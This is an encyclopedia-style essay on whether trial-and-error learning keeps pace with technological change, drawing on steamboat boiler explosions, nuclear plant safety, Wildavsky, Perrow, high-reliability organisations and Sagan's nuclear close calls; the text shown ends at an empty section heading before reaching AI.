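# Rate of technological change and learning safety by trial and error: aviation, nuclear power, medicines, software, finance and AI

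## How a field learns safety from its accidents

Learning safety by trial and error means putting a technology to use, observing what goes wrong, and correcting it. Many of the rules that protect people from dangerous machines began as responses to particular accidents. By the time people have noticed a failure, found its cause and got a remedy to everyone who uses the technology, its makers may have moved on to a design that the remedy no longer fits. Whether learning from accidents keeps up with a changing technology depends on how long each of these steps takes and how much of what people learn from one design still holds for the next.

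### From accident to remedy

A *hidden fault* is a flaw in a design, a rule or its use that nobody yet knows about. People discover such faults through *exposure*, the amount of use in which a fault could appear, such as flights, reactor-years or patients treated. If a fault causes an accident about once in a million trips, discovering it through accidents will take roughly a million trips. That may take a busy industry weeks and a small one decades.

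Then something has to go visibly wrong, though it need not be a disaster. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, treat near misses and accidents as having similar causes and differing only in whether some defence or recovery stopped the sequence in time. A field that studies its near misses can therefore learn much of what accidents would teach it, with far less harm. Some harms give no such signal, because they appear years after their cause or look like ordinary bad luck.

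The people who saw the failure must next report it, but often they don't. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by a European association of safety specialists, lists the usual reasons: workers fear blame, managers pay bonuses for accident-free days, or earlier reports changed nothing. Once a failure is reported, investigators must work out why it happened. They may stop at the part that broke or the operator who skipped a step, without examining the conditions that made the failure likely. Sometimes the science needed to explain the failure does not exist yet.

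A fix based on a wrong diagnosis may do nothing, and a good fix helps only where people adopt it. In three Dutch companies studied by Drupsteen and her co-authors, staff usually carried out remedies where the incident had happened and rarely told the rest of the company, including places with the same weakness. The last step is to check that the fix worked by comparing accidents per unit of exposure before and after it. None of the three companies could give an example of checking whether a remedy had prevented further incidents.

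The same researchers asked 303 Dutch safety professionals where learning most often got stuck. The respondents most often named evaluation (20% of answers) and reporting (19%). They also rated their organisations on four broad stages: 65% thought theirs investigated well, 60% that it planned remedies well, 51% that it carried them out well and 38% that it evaluated them well. Multiplying these shares gives about 8%, and Drupsteen and colleagues conclude that organisations use less than a tenth of what they could learn. But the multiplication assumes that a company good at one stage is no more likely to be good at the next. If the same companies do everything well, the true share could be as high as 38%, the figure for the weakest stage, which would still mean that organisations miss most of what they could learn.

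### Steam boilers, 1800 to 1915

Nineteenth-century boiler explosions illustrate every step and most of the ways a step can go wrong. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, tells their early history in a paper reprinted in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt thought the danger of explosion unacceptable. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon built high-pressure engines.

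The first warning came quickly, when a boiler blew up at Greenwich on 8 September 1803. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills, who says that the boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and that a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. In the United States, Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly steamboat explosion followed in June 1816, aboard the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio.

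Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how far people travelled by steamboat each year on the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, and how often boilers exploded per mile travelled. Multiplying their rates by their mileage recovers the number of explosions and deaths.

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles |
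|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 30 | 80 |
| 1835 | 409 | 9 | 100 | 22 |
| 1845 | 1,031 | 13 | 84 | 13 |
| 1855 | 2,419 | 7 | 52 | 3 |

Figures for single years are noisy, and the early ones are based on only a few events, but the table helps to resolve an apparent disagreement among historians. Leveson describes a technology out of control, with explosions still increasing after engineers had added safety devices. Langlois and his co-authors describe one that became steadily safer from the start. Both were true up to the 1840s, because the risk per mile fell but the number of miles travelled grew even faster, so more boilers exploded. The Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions and 2,562 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848.

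One hidden fault was in the water supply. Crews kept up steam while a boat stood at a landing so that it could leave sooner, but the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped with the engine. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. This is why the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks. Rivermen knew that low water and explosions went together, but they did not know why.

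Engineers of the time understood the engine far better than the boiler. They fitted boilers with safety valves and with soft alloy plugs that were meant to melt and let the steam out if the boiler overheated. Operators who wanted more work from their engines overrode these devices. One theory of why boilers exploded was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Another was that fresh water flashed into steam of enormous pressure when it entered an overheated boiler.

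The explosion of the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis in February 1830, which killed about 60 people, finally led to funding for research. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that the Treasury first sent out two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, to run experiments. Its members built small boilers, including one made of glass, and blew others up in a quarry. By 1836 they had disproved both theories by showing that the water did not decompose and that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure. They also showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as surely as a sudden one, and that steam pressure could force some of the metals out of the alloy plugs, making the plugs unreliable. By then, twenty years had passed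 since the *Washington* exploded, and a full account of how steam forms in a boiler was still decades away.

Congress did nothing with the findings until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, but *Invention & Technology* reports more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors, which implies more than 180 deaths. That July, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months and to pay the inspector five dollars each time. The act did not specify any testing methods.

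The second law, which the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852, was very different. It required inspectors to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit, up to 165 pounds per square inch for boilers that would run at 110. (Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler splits under such a test without exploding.) Inspectors also had to make sure the feed water kept flowing whether or not the boat was moving, and could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach.

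A panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council had recommended two of these measures in 1817: testing boilers under pressure, as gunmakers tested barrels, and keeping a second safety valve locked. The state legislature ignored the panel, so ignorance of what caused the explosions explains only part of the 35-year delay. The Franklin Institute's own committee did think that nobody would agree to regulation until somebody could explain the explosions.

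Knowledge also travelled slowly among the people who ran the boilers. The Franklin Institute's report appeared in its journal and in 500 separate copies, but it did not circulate widely until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long abstracts in a report with a printing of 10,000. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, retells a steamboat captain's account of the *Knoxville*, whose engineer sent away a boy selling a pamphlet on boiler explosions, saying that he understood his business. The boat blew apart at New Orleans later that day, in December 1850. Compliance with the law of 1852 was slow too. In 1853 Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that most steamboats in its district were still not ready to meet the requirements, months after they should have come into full force.

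Langlois and his co-authors looked for a drop in explosions after each law, beyond what the existing trend would have produced. They found none after the 1838 law but a clear one after the 1852 law. In 1853 there were 2.2 explosions per billion person-miles, compared with the 9.5 expected from the earlier trend. By 1860 the trend alone would have brought the rate down to 3.7, against an actual 2.2, so the law seems to have brought forward an improvement that would partly have happened anyway. The law's effect may have been smaller than these figures suggest, because steam pumps that kept feeding the boiler at the dock had come into wide use just before it passed, and a comparison of dates cannot fully separate the two.

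One fix that failed was the Evans safety guard, an alarm based on fusible alloy. The Treasury had it installed on hundreds of steamboats by 1855, but it apparently worked badly, and engineers' resistance had ended its use by the early 1860s. Major disasters also remained possible after the accident rate fell. The *Sultana* disaster killed more than 1,500 people in 1865, while the 1852 law was in force, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

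Congress had passed laws for passenger steamers, but the same lessons took another half-century to reach boilers in factories and locomotives. In March 1905, an old backup boiler exploded in the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. No state then had a legal code for boilers, according to *Engineering History*, an account by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Massachusetts published rules in 1908. ASME formed a committee in 1911, with volunteers from manufacturers, users and government, and published the 1914 edition of its boiler code in 1915. Most states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law.

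In Britain, a parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, without result. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how Parliament later passed separate acts for ships and railways but set up no state inspection of factory boilers. Private bodies inspected some of these boilers instead. From 1854, the Manchester Steam Users' Association sent engineers to inspect the boilers of factory owners who subscribed. The association counted 88 deaths from boiler explosions in 1876, and an MP cited the figure to the government the next year, according to Hansard. The *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882* required owners to report any explosion within 24 hours.

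In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. Leveson credits stricter British standards, and the fall in British deaths from an earlier 88 makes that plausible, but the comparison between the countries doesn't account for how many boilers each had. In 1895 the responsible British minister told the Commons that he had no certain figure. He guessed 150,000 to 200,000 and from that estimated one explosion a year for every 2,000 boilers, the same rate as in 1871 (Hansard). Without a reliable count, nobody could tell whether boilers had become less likely to explode or explosions were only killing fewer people.

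### Whether the lessons arrive in time

Three more terms make it possible to compare boilers with other technologies. *Learning time* is the time from a technology's first use until people have noticed a fault, explained it and fixed it wherever the technology is in use. It was roughly 45 years for American passenger steamboats, from Fulton's launch in 1807 to the early 1850s, and more than a century for American factory boilers. The *generation interval* is the time between major versions of a technology. *Carry-over* is the share of lessons from one generation that still hold for the next.

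Experience with Watt's low-pressure boilers gave little guidance on what ten times the pressure would do to iron plates and rivets. But western steamboat builders had settled on a standard engine by the end of the 1830s and afterwards mainly added power, so findings from 1836 still applied in 1852. The boats wore out fast (the average one in service was little more than three years old), and this probably helped, since a better boiler could reach most of the fleet within a decade without anyone refitting old boats. For a lesson to stay useful, the design has to stay much the same, but individual machines can be replaced quickly.

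If builders had adopted a new kind of boiler every five years, the physics in the Franklin Institute's report would still have applied. But the 1852 rule, which allowed 110 pounds of pressure in a boiler 42 inches wide with quarter-inch iron plates, would have been out of date before inspectors could enforce it.

People disagree over what to do when a technology is new and its faults are still hidden. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that trial and error is the main source of safety, and that a society that forbids the trials also loses the knowledge that would have made it safer. Others hold that some accidents are too large or too lasting to serve as lessons, so people must rely on *anticipation*, which means predicting a danger and preventing it before anyone uses the technology. Leveson's comparison of boilers with software lends support to a third view, that the rate of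 change determines which approach is possible, because trial and error protects people only while its lessons arrive before the technology has changed.

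## The case for trial and error

Wildavsky, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, made his fullest case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He agreed that governments should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, but thought they tried to far too often. He thought people usually become safer by taking risks, making mistakes and learning how to recover. He called this *resilience*, the ability to absorb an unexpected harm, recover from it and improve.

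### Trial without error

Wildavsky argued against a rule he called "trial without error". He attributed it to the economist David Pearce, who wanted to keep new technologies out of use until someone had solved the problems they would create. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) had already objected that nothing new can meet this standard. A technology's makers would have to prove that it will do no harm, which means ruling out an endless series of imagined harms. Much of the knowledge they need comes only from using the technology, which the rule forbids.

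He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed this test. He was probably right, since nobody in 1800 could have guaranteed that a high-pressure boiler would not explode.

The rule also keeps out safer methods, because they are new too, and the old hazards go on doing harm in the meantime. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Walter Olson's favourable review of the book in *Reason*, lists cases in which avoiding one risk pushes people towards another. If a government blocks nuclear power, people burn more coal and wood. If needless precautions make flying more expensive, more people drive. Olson doesn't estimate how many deaths each switch causes, so these cases show only how a precaution could do harm.

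A simple comparison shows when delay costs lives. Suppose a new method would save *b* lives a year compared with the old one, but has a probability *p* of containing a hidden fault that would kill *h* people before anyone fixed it. Testing takes *t* years and has a probability *q* of finding the fault if it is there. On average, the delay saves lives only if

*q* × *p* × *h* > *b* × *t*

Suppose a new method would save 100 lives a year but has a 10% chance of a fault that would kill 500 people. Two years of testing with an even chance of finding the fault would prevent 25 deaths on average, but 200 people whom the method would have saved would die during the delay. If the fault would kill 100,000 people instead, the same tests would prevent 5,000 deaths on average.

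This way of counting fits Wildavsky's own standard. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long review by the sociologist James Short (1990), quotes that standard as "net benefit" in place of "no harm". Much of Wildavsky's argument is in effect about *q*, since he argues that people who don't know what to look for seldom find the fault, however long they wait. The critics who worry about catastrophe are mostly thinking about *h*.

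### Why taking risks can make people safer

Wildavsky also argued that the same objects carry both safety and danger, so nobody can simply choose the safe ones. In a radio interview with Michael Phillips, *Aaron Wildavsky*, he gave the example of the potato. Its skin holds the vitamins, but he reasoned that the skin is also where a potato would keep the poisons that ward off predators. Chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, and people accept this risk because untreated water would make them ill in other ways. It takes many trials to find the combinations that do more good than harm.

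An activity can be dangerous in the short term but protective in the long term. FEE's *Book Review* (1989), written by the economist John Semmens for a free-market foundation, explains Wildavsky's "jogger's dilemma". A person is more likely to die during an hour of running than during an hour of rest, but people who run regularly tend to live longer. Wildavsky thought societies also need this kind of exercise, and in a passage that Short quotes, he recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses" to keep a society's ways of coping in working order. A small failure can reveal a fault while few people depend on the technology, and it gives people practice in responding.

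Wildavsky found support in ecology. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, describes his use of C. S. Holling's finding that populations living through extreme swings of climate absorbed shocks better than populations in steady conditions. Wildavsky drew from such cases a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. The analogy helps explain why a market can survive the failure of many firms, but it is less reassuring when the parts are people.

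His last reason concerned dangers that nobody has thought of, and his example was AIDS. Nobody could have prepared a remedy in advance, but a biotechnology industry that had grown up for other reasons could start looking for one. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia entry by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, lists the resources that can serve against almost any danger: organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. Money spent on preventing a harm that would never have happened is no longer available for dealing with actual harms.

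### When Wildavsky would choose prevention

In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, the book's fourth chapter, Wildavsky says anticipation requires people to know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then to act on that knowledge. In Short's account, the choice between anticipation and resilience comes down to two questions: how well people can predict the danger, and how well they know what to do about it.

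| | People know what to do | People don't know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable danger** | Anticipation | Mostly resilience |
| **Unpredictable danger** | Mostly resilience | Resilience |

Wildavsky thought few cases fell in the top left box. He told Phillips that he had asked many people and searched the literature for anyone who had predicted an important development in his lifetime, such as the computer revolution or feminism, and had found no one. But predicting a social revolution is much harder than predicting that a pressure vessel may burst. Watt foresaw boiler explosions, and the Philadelphia panel of 1817 knew how to test for weak boilers. By Wildavsky's own conditions, the Pennsylvania legislature should have acted on the panel's advice.

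### Earthquake supports in nuclear plants

The book's chapter on nuclear power examines whether adding safety devices makes a reactor safer. *Nuclear Power Regulation* (Nichols and Wildavsky, 1987) is a shorter version. One case is the protection of pipes against earthquakes. Over the years, American regulators required more and stronger supports, including snubbers, which are hydraulic or mechanical devices that anchor a pipe to the reactor building and damp its vibration. An inspector told Nichols and Wildavsky that the number of snubbers had grown from four to 4,000 or 5,000, and that listing them took up about a third of some plants' technical specifications.

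Snubbers can fail, and workers who remove them for inspection may put them back out of line. The extra supports also obstruct pipe inspections, which take longer and expose workers to more radiation in the cramped buildings of older plants. Stiff piping is also strained more in ordinary operation, because pipes heat up or cool down by hundreds of degrees whenever operators start or stop the reactor. This happens far more often than a strong earthquake, so supports added to protect pipes in an earthquake could increase the more common risk of damage from heating and cooling.

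This case belongs in the top right box of the table. Engineers knew that earthquakes would come, but they knew less about how thousands of supports would affect the rest of the plant. Nichols and Wildavsky give evidence about mechanisms, but they don't weigh the pipe failures that snubbers caused against the earthquake damage they would prevent. They also say that nobody knows how safe the regulators' approach has left the plants.

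Regulators sometimes saw such trade-offs. The owner of the St. Lucie plant in Florida proposed briefly running its emergency diesel generators whenever the power grid was on alert, to check that they worked. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided against requiring this, because running the engines without a load could make them less reliable in a real emergency. Nichols and Wildavsky thought such decisions were rare.

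### The reply on Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Wildavsky had argued in *American Scientist* that "no risk is the highest risk of all". He expected readers to say that the accident had refuted him, and he wrote a reply dated 1 April.

Wildavsky replied that an accident does not show that people should have demanded a guarantee against accidents. He argued that first models are rarely reliable, and that later generations can remove their faults only if the first models are built. He also asked which of the other energy sources that people could afford in the next decade was supposed to be safer than nuclear power. Nor did he accept choosing the most cautious option as a solution, because a proper risk assessment already takes account of how bad each outcome would be.

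The rest of the letter is less one-sided than its opening. Wildavsky wanted a balance between anticipation and resilience, with precautions against only the "most likely or most dangerous" evils. He wanted the country to use several sources of energy so that it could cope if one failed, and said he would limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry.

He wrote before anyone knew how badly the accident had damaged the reactor, so his reply rests on principle. The later article offers better evidence for it. Hydrogen had built up and burned inside the containment building, and afterwards the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required new plants to withstand a burn at least as large. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chose to fit its new Sequoyah plant with igniters that would burn off the gas before much collected. This is the kind of learning from error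 that Wildavsky described. But the containment building was there to hold the pressure because engineers had anticipated a serious accident. Without it, the accident could have done far more harm.

In his account of successive generations, he also assumed that carry-over is high. He saw speed as an advantage of trial and error, which he described as "decentralized" and "rapidly moving" and contrasted with slow central regulation.

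### Small, visible and survivable errors

Trial and error works best when mistakes are small, people notice them, and enough survives for someone to try again. Wildavsky said mistakes should be small because the purpose of trial and error was to court small dangers to avoid or lessen big ones.

Wildavsky also recognised that some errors leave no chance of recovery. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if a society were so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, it would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". The rule of sacrifice is similar in that it allows parts to fail only if the whole survives. In the book Wildavsky added that backups protect a system only if they don't fail together with the parts they back up. Short calls this caveat critical because, in the complex systems of closely linked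 parts that the sociologist Charles Perrow had studied, one failure can set off others.

Yet the two questions in the table leave out how bad the harm could be. A danger that is catastrophic and hard to predict falls in a box marked for resilience, even if recovery would be impossible. Wildavsky and Weiner came close to answering this objection when they pointed out that people can imagine any number of nightmares, and that a society could exhaust itself preparing for them all. This is a good reason to choose carefully which possible catastrophes to prepare for, as the 1979 letter recommended, but it doesn't make an unpredictable catastrophe any safer to risk.

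His comments to Phillips about releasing genetically engineered organisms show the difficulty. He said the benefits were large and likely, the danger was remote, and nobody had caught so much as a cold from the work. A clean record is good evidence against frequent harms but poor evidence against rare ones. After 1,000 independent trials without harm, a true rate of about 3 in 1,000 is still statistically plausible. That rate may be acceptable if the harm is one sick farmhand, but not if it is a famine.

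Wildavsky's theory is weakest on hidden harms. He defined resilience as coping with dangers after they have "become manifest", but some harms stay hidden for years. Short notes that personal injury law has neither deterred companies from causing latent injuries nor properly compensated the victims. Wildavsky and Wildavsky reply, in effect, that the risks from low doses of industrial chemicals are probably tiny, and that the models used to estimate them can differ by a factor of thousands. If so, the models cannot be used to establish that a chemical is dangerous, but experience may not establish that it is safe either, because a small increase in a common cancer is easily mistaken for chance.

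### What reviewers disputed

Much of Wildavsky's evidence came from the period from 1870 to 1970, when nearly every increase in wealth came with greater safety from accidents and disease (*Richer is Safer*, 1980). The encyclopedia entry adds an estimate by the lawyer Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If extra income protects people this well, an expensive safety rule can cause more deaths than it prevents.

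Katzman (1988), in a review also called *Searching for Safety*, agreed that wealth had made people safer on average but doubted that a little more of it always would. Utah was poorer than Nevada but had a much higher life expectancy, and American infants died at a higher rate than those in most industrial countries. Wildavsky had acknowledged in 1980 that the highest levels of wealth might be an exception. This matters because he most wanted to loosen regulations in rich countries. Comparisons of income also cannot show by themselves how much wealth protects health, since illness lowers earnings too.

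Even where wealth protects people, it may do so by paying for prevention. The encyclopedia entry's table shows American deaths from typhoid falling from 26.7 per 100,000 people a year in 1900–04 to 0.1 in 1950. Much of this fall was due to clean water and sewers, which protect people before they get ill. Wildavsky could accept this, since he approved of public-health measures whose effects people understood. But he also inferred from the general improvement in safety that the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thought this went too far, because governments had helped to bring about the improvement by monitoring public health, and many supposedly new hazards were old ones that better monitoring had revealed.

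Short also doubted that companies' short-term interests would lead them to learn from their errors. The steamboat owners who refused to help the Treasury's investigators are an example. As he acknowledged, governments also cut corners and conceal information, so handing control to a regulator does not remove the problem. He would have put more effort into basic science, because he thought experience without theory was a poor basis for prediction. The Franklin Institute's experiments support him in part, because its members learned from explosions but caused them in a quarry, away from passengers.

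Wildavsky openly counted total benefits and harms and gave little attention to how they were distributed. Katzman suggested compensating the victims of new technologies, which would spread the burden of learning and might make people more willing to accept the risks. He was surprised that Wildavsky attacked the courts' role in compensation. According to Short, Wildavsky objected that judges had begun to hold defendants liable without proof of negligence, which drove up insurance costs and kept useful products off the market. Compensation can make the distribution fairer, but it does little for people who die or who cannot prove what harmed them.

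Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, doubted that less regulation and freer markets would produce more safety. But Wildavsky's account of learning does not depend on his preference for markets. For example, Congress passed the steamboat law of 1852, a federal regulation, after decades of explosions had shown where boilers failed.

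## The case for prevention in advance

Steamboats exploded often enough for people to study the explosions and eventually pass an effective law. People can't learn this way about a technology's worst accident if it happens once in a million years. Several writers have argued that people must guard against such accidents in advance, but they disagree about whether anyone can do so reliably.

### Accidents too rare to measure

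Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that science cannot answer in practice. One example in his *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers might calculate it as one in ten million per reactor per year, but checking that figure directly would require running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

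Even that might not settle the matter. If the true rate is *r* accidents per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *N* reactor-years is

e^(−*r* × *N*)

If the calculated rate of one accident per ten million reactor-years is correct, there is a 37% chance of seeing no accident in Weinberg's ten million reactor-years. Operators would need about 30 million reactor-years without an accident to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher.

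Small harms raise the same difficulty. American rules then allowed groups of people living near a nuclear installation an average dose of 170 millirems of radiation a year. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Weinberg reported that detecting that increase with 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice. Ten million mice would be enough at a dose about thirty times higher, but the experimenters would have to assume that low doses work in the same way as high ones.

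Engineers therefore estimate how often rare accidents will happen from the failure rates of parts, which they can test. Weinberg distrusted the results because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way an accident could happen. Suppose an accident happens only if three safeguards fail together, and each fails once in 200 demands. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in eight million demands. But if a shared cause, such as a flood or a bad repair, disables all three once in 10,000 demands, accidents will be about 800 times more frequent, and tests on the separate safeguards may never reveal that cause.

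Size and lifespan also limit how much engineers can learn by trial and error. They can build a full-scale jet engine and run it until its weaknesses appear, but nobody builds a trial version of a huge dam. Because a dam may stand for a century, waiting to see how the first one aged before starting the next would make little sense.

Weinberg wanted scientists to admit where their knowledge ended and the public to help decide the questions beyond it. He did not conclude that people should give up such technologies, and he hoped engineers could make some disputes unimportant by reducing the danger. They had already learned to build reactors that released a hundredth or less of the permitted radiation, so the health effects of radiation at the old limit mattered less. He had similar hopes for inherently safe reactors, which he thought would avoid much of the controversy, as he wrote in *Science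 and Its Limits*.

### Failures that combine

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) offers a general theory of unforeseen failures, in which two properties make a system prone to them. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not understand at the time. *Tight coupling* means that processes run fast, steps must follow a fixed order, and people cannot easily pause or find a substitute for something that has failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow was most worried about systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants.

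One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to be beside the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire team opened a door, met a series of explosions and retreated. Three nearly empty gas tanks, stored just inside the door, had burst in the heat, but the team believed that the oil was still giving off explosive gas. Perrow doubted that a rule against keeping tanks there would make ships safer, because nobody knows where the next fire will be.

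Perrow doubts that people can learn from experience to prevent accidents caused by combinations of failures, mainly because there are so many possible combinations. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 41 billion possible sets of four. Nearly all are harmless, but an accident reveals only one of the dangerous ones. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on normal accident theory, four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four alone.

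The fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow thought that extra safeguards often make a system harder to understand, and Nichols and Wildavsky made a similar point about the pipe supports in nuclear plants. But Wildavsky wanted fewer precautions and more trials, while Perrow wanted society to abandon some technologies and to scale back others sharply or redesign them so that failures could not spread.

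Perrow used "normal" to mean that such accidents are inescapable, however rare. This makes the theory hard to refute, since a long record without accidents is compatible with it. The theory also explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow judged that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not accidents of this kind, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

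Perrow also accepted that experience can help. Jet engines are simpler than the piston engines they replaced, and air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft further apart. So people can learn to prevent even these accidents by changing the system's structure. Perrow's case is strongest when they add another alarm without changing that structure.

### Organisations that rarely fail

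*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini of the University of California, Berkeley, drew on studies of air traffic control, a Californian power company and US Navy aircraft carriers. These organisations seemed to be doing what Perrow thought impossible, because each had many chances to fail disastrously and almost never did. Such *high-reliability organisations* cannot wait to learn from their worst error, because they may not get another chance, so they look for small errors and treat them as warnings.

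*High reliability organizations* (2019) draws on Sagan's account to summarise several habits that researchers found these organisations shared. Leaders put avoiding serious failures first, and staff duplicate important checks. People train constantly, study near misses and rehearse for failures that have not happened yet. Aircraft carriers performed well with young crews and with half their officers leaving each year, so individual experience seems to matter less than one might expect.

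The sharpest disagreement with Perrow was about who should be in charge. Perrow argued that tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for debate, while complexity requires local control, because only the people on the spot can see what is going wrong. He thought no organisation could fully have both. La Porte and Consolini reported that the organisations they studied switched between the two. Staff followed rank and procedure in quiet periods, deferred to whoever had the relevant skill when work became intense, and took up rehearsed roles in an emergency.

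This is good evidence that the dilemma can be solved in some places, but weaker evidence that the habits made these organisations safe, because the researchers picked them for their good records and less successful ones may have had many of the same habits. Carrier crews and controllers also get more practice than most organisations that guard against a once-in-a-century disaster, because they repeat the same operations thousands of times and quickly see when one goes slightly wrong.

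### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan wanted a case in which the two theories would lead people to expect different things, and he chose the American nuclear arsenal. It should have suited the high-reliability side. The armed forces had money, disciplined staff and every reason to avoid an accident. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reproduces Sagan's comparison of the theories, which includes these points:

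| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Priorities** | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other goals |
| **Backups** | Make the whole more reliable | Add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| **Training** | Keeps operations reliable | Cannot cover what nobody has imagined |
| **Learning from accidents** | Can work, with help from simulations | Suffers from blame, poor reports and rewritten history |

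In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan described many close calls that he found in formerly classified archives. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons got lost and flew into the Soviet warning net, and Air Force officers tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. Sagan concluded that the arsenal had all the characteristics in the right-hand column.

One accident shows how a backup can create a danger. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been monitoring the early-warning radar there so that commanders could tell a signal failure from a Soviet attack. If the bombs had exploded, commanders could have mistaken the crash for such an attack. The day after the crash, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

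People did learn from Thule, but they had already had a warning in 1961, when a B-52 dropped two bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and only a low-voltage switch kept one of them from exploding. Borrie also describes how the Air Force resisted extra safety devices that weapons scientists proposed in the 1970s, because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. Perrow had said little about such rivalries, and Sagan added them to the theory as a reason why organisations fail to act on lessons they already have.

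Fixing one fault did not always help prevent the next. In November 1979, staff at the North American air defence headquarters mistook a training tape for a real attack. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm of a massive Soviet strike.

Defenders of high-reliability theory can answer that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, so some defence worked every time. But the record is too short to be strong evidence. Borrie reprints a list, compiled by the research institute Chatham House, of 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which states came close to using nuclear weapons. If each had carried the same independent chance of ending in nuclear use, the fact that none did would still be compatible with a chance of about one in five per incident. This is only a rough guide, because the incidents were not really alike.

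Sagan's evidence strongly challenges the idea that money, discipline and good intentions will make any technology safe, but it is weaker support for the claim that a catastrophe is inevitable. Secrecy may also explain some of what he found, because outsiders could not examine errors in handling the nuclear arsenal as they could a plane crash.

### Who has to prove what

Sagan wanted to shift the burden of proof to people who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe indefinitely. The *precautionary principle* applies a similar idea to the environment and health. Governments adopted a version of it at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, agreeing that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

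Weinberg's arithmetic supports this modest version. If nobody can measure how likely a catastrophe is, a government that waits for proof of danger may get it only when the catastrophe happens. The Rio wording doesn't settle which threats are serious enough or which measures are cost-effective.

Stronger versions, which demand proof of safety first, come close to what Wildavsky attacked as "trial without error". Weinberg pointed out that no finite experiment can prove a thing harmless, which supports Wildavsky's objection.

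The strong versions also give poor guidance when every choice could end badly. Supporters of nuclear deterrence believe that giving up the weapons would make a major war more likely, so they could ask for proof that it would not before anyone disarms. Shifting the burden of proof makes most sense when the worst outcome of going ahead is much worse than the worst outcome of holding back, and when the losses from holding back are tolerable.

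### Protecting early and learning from small errors

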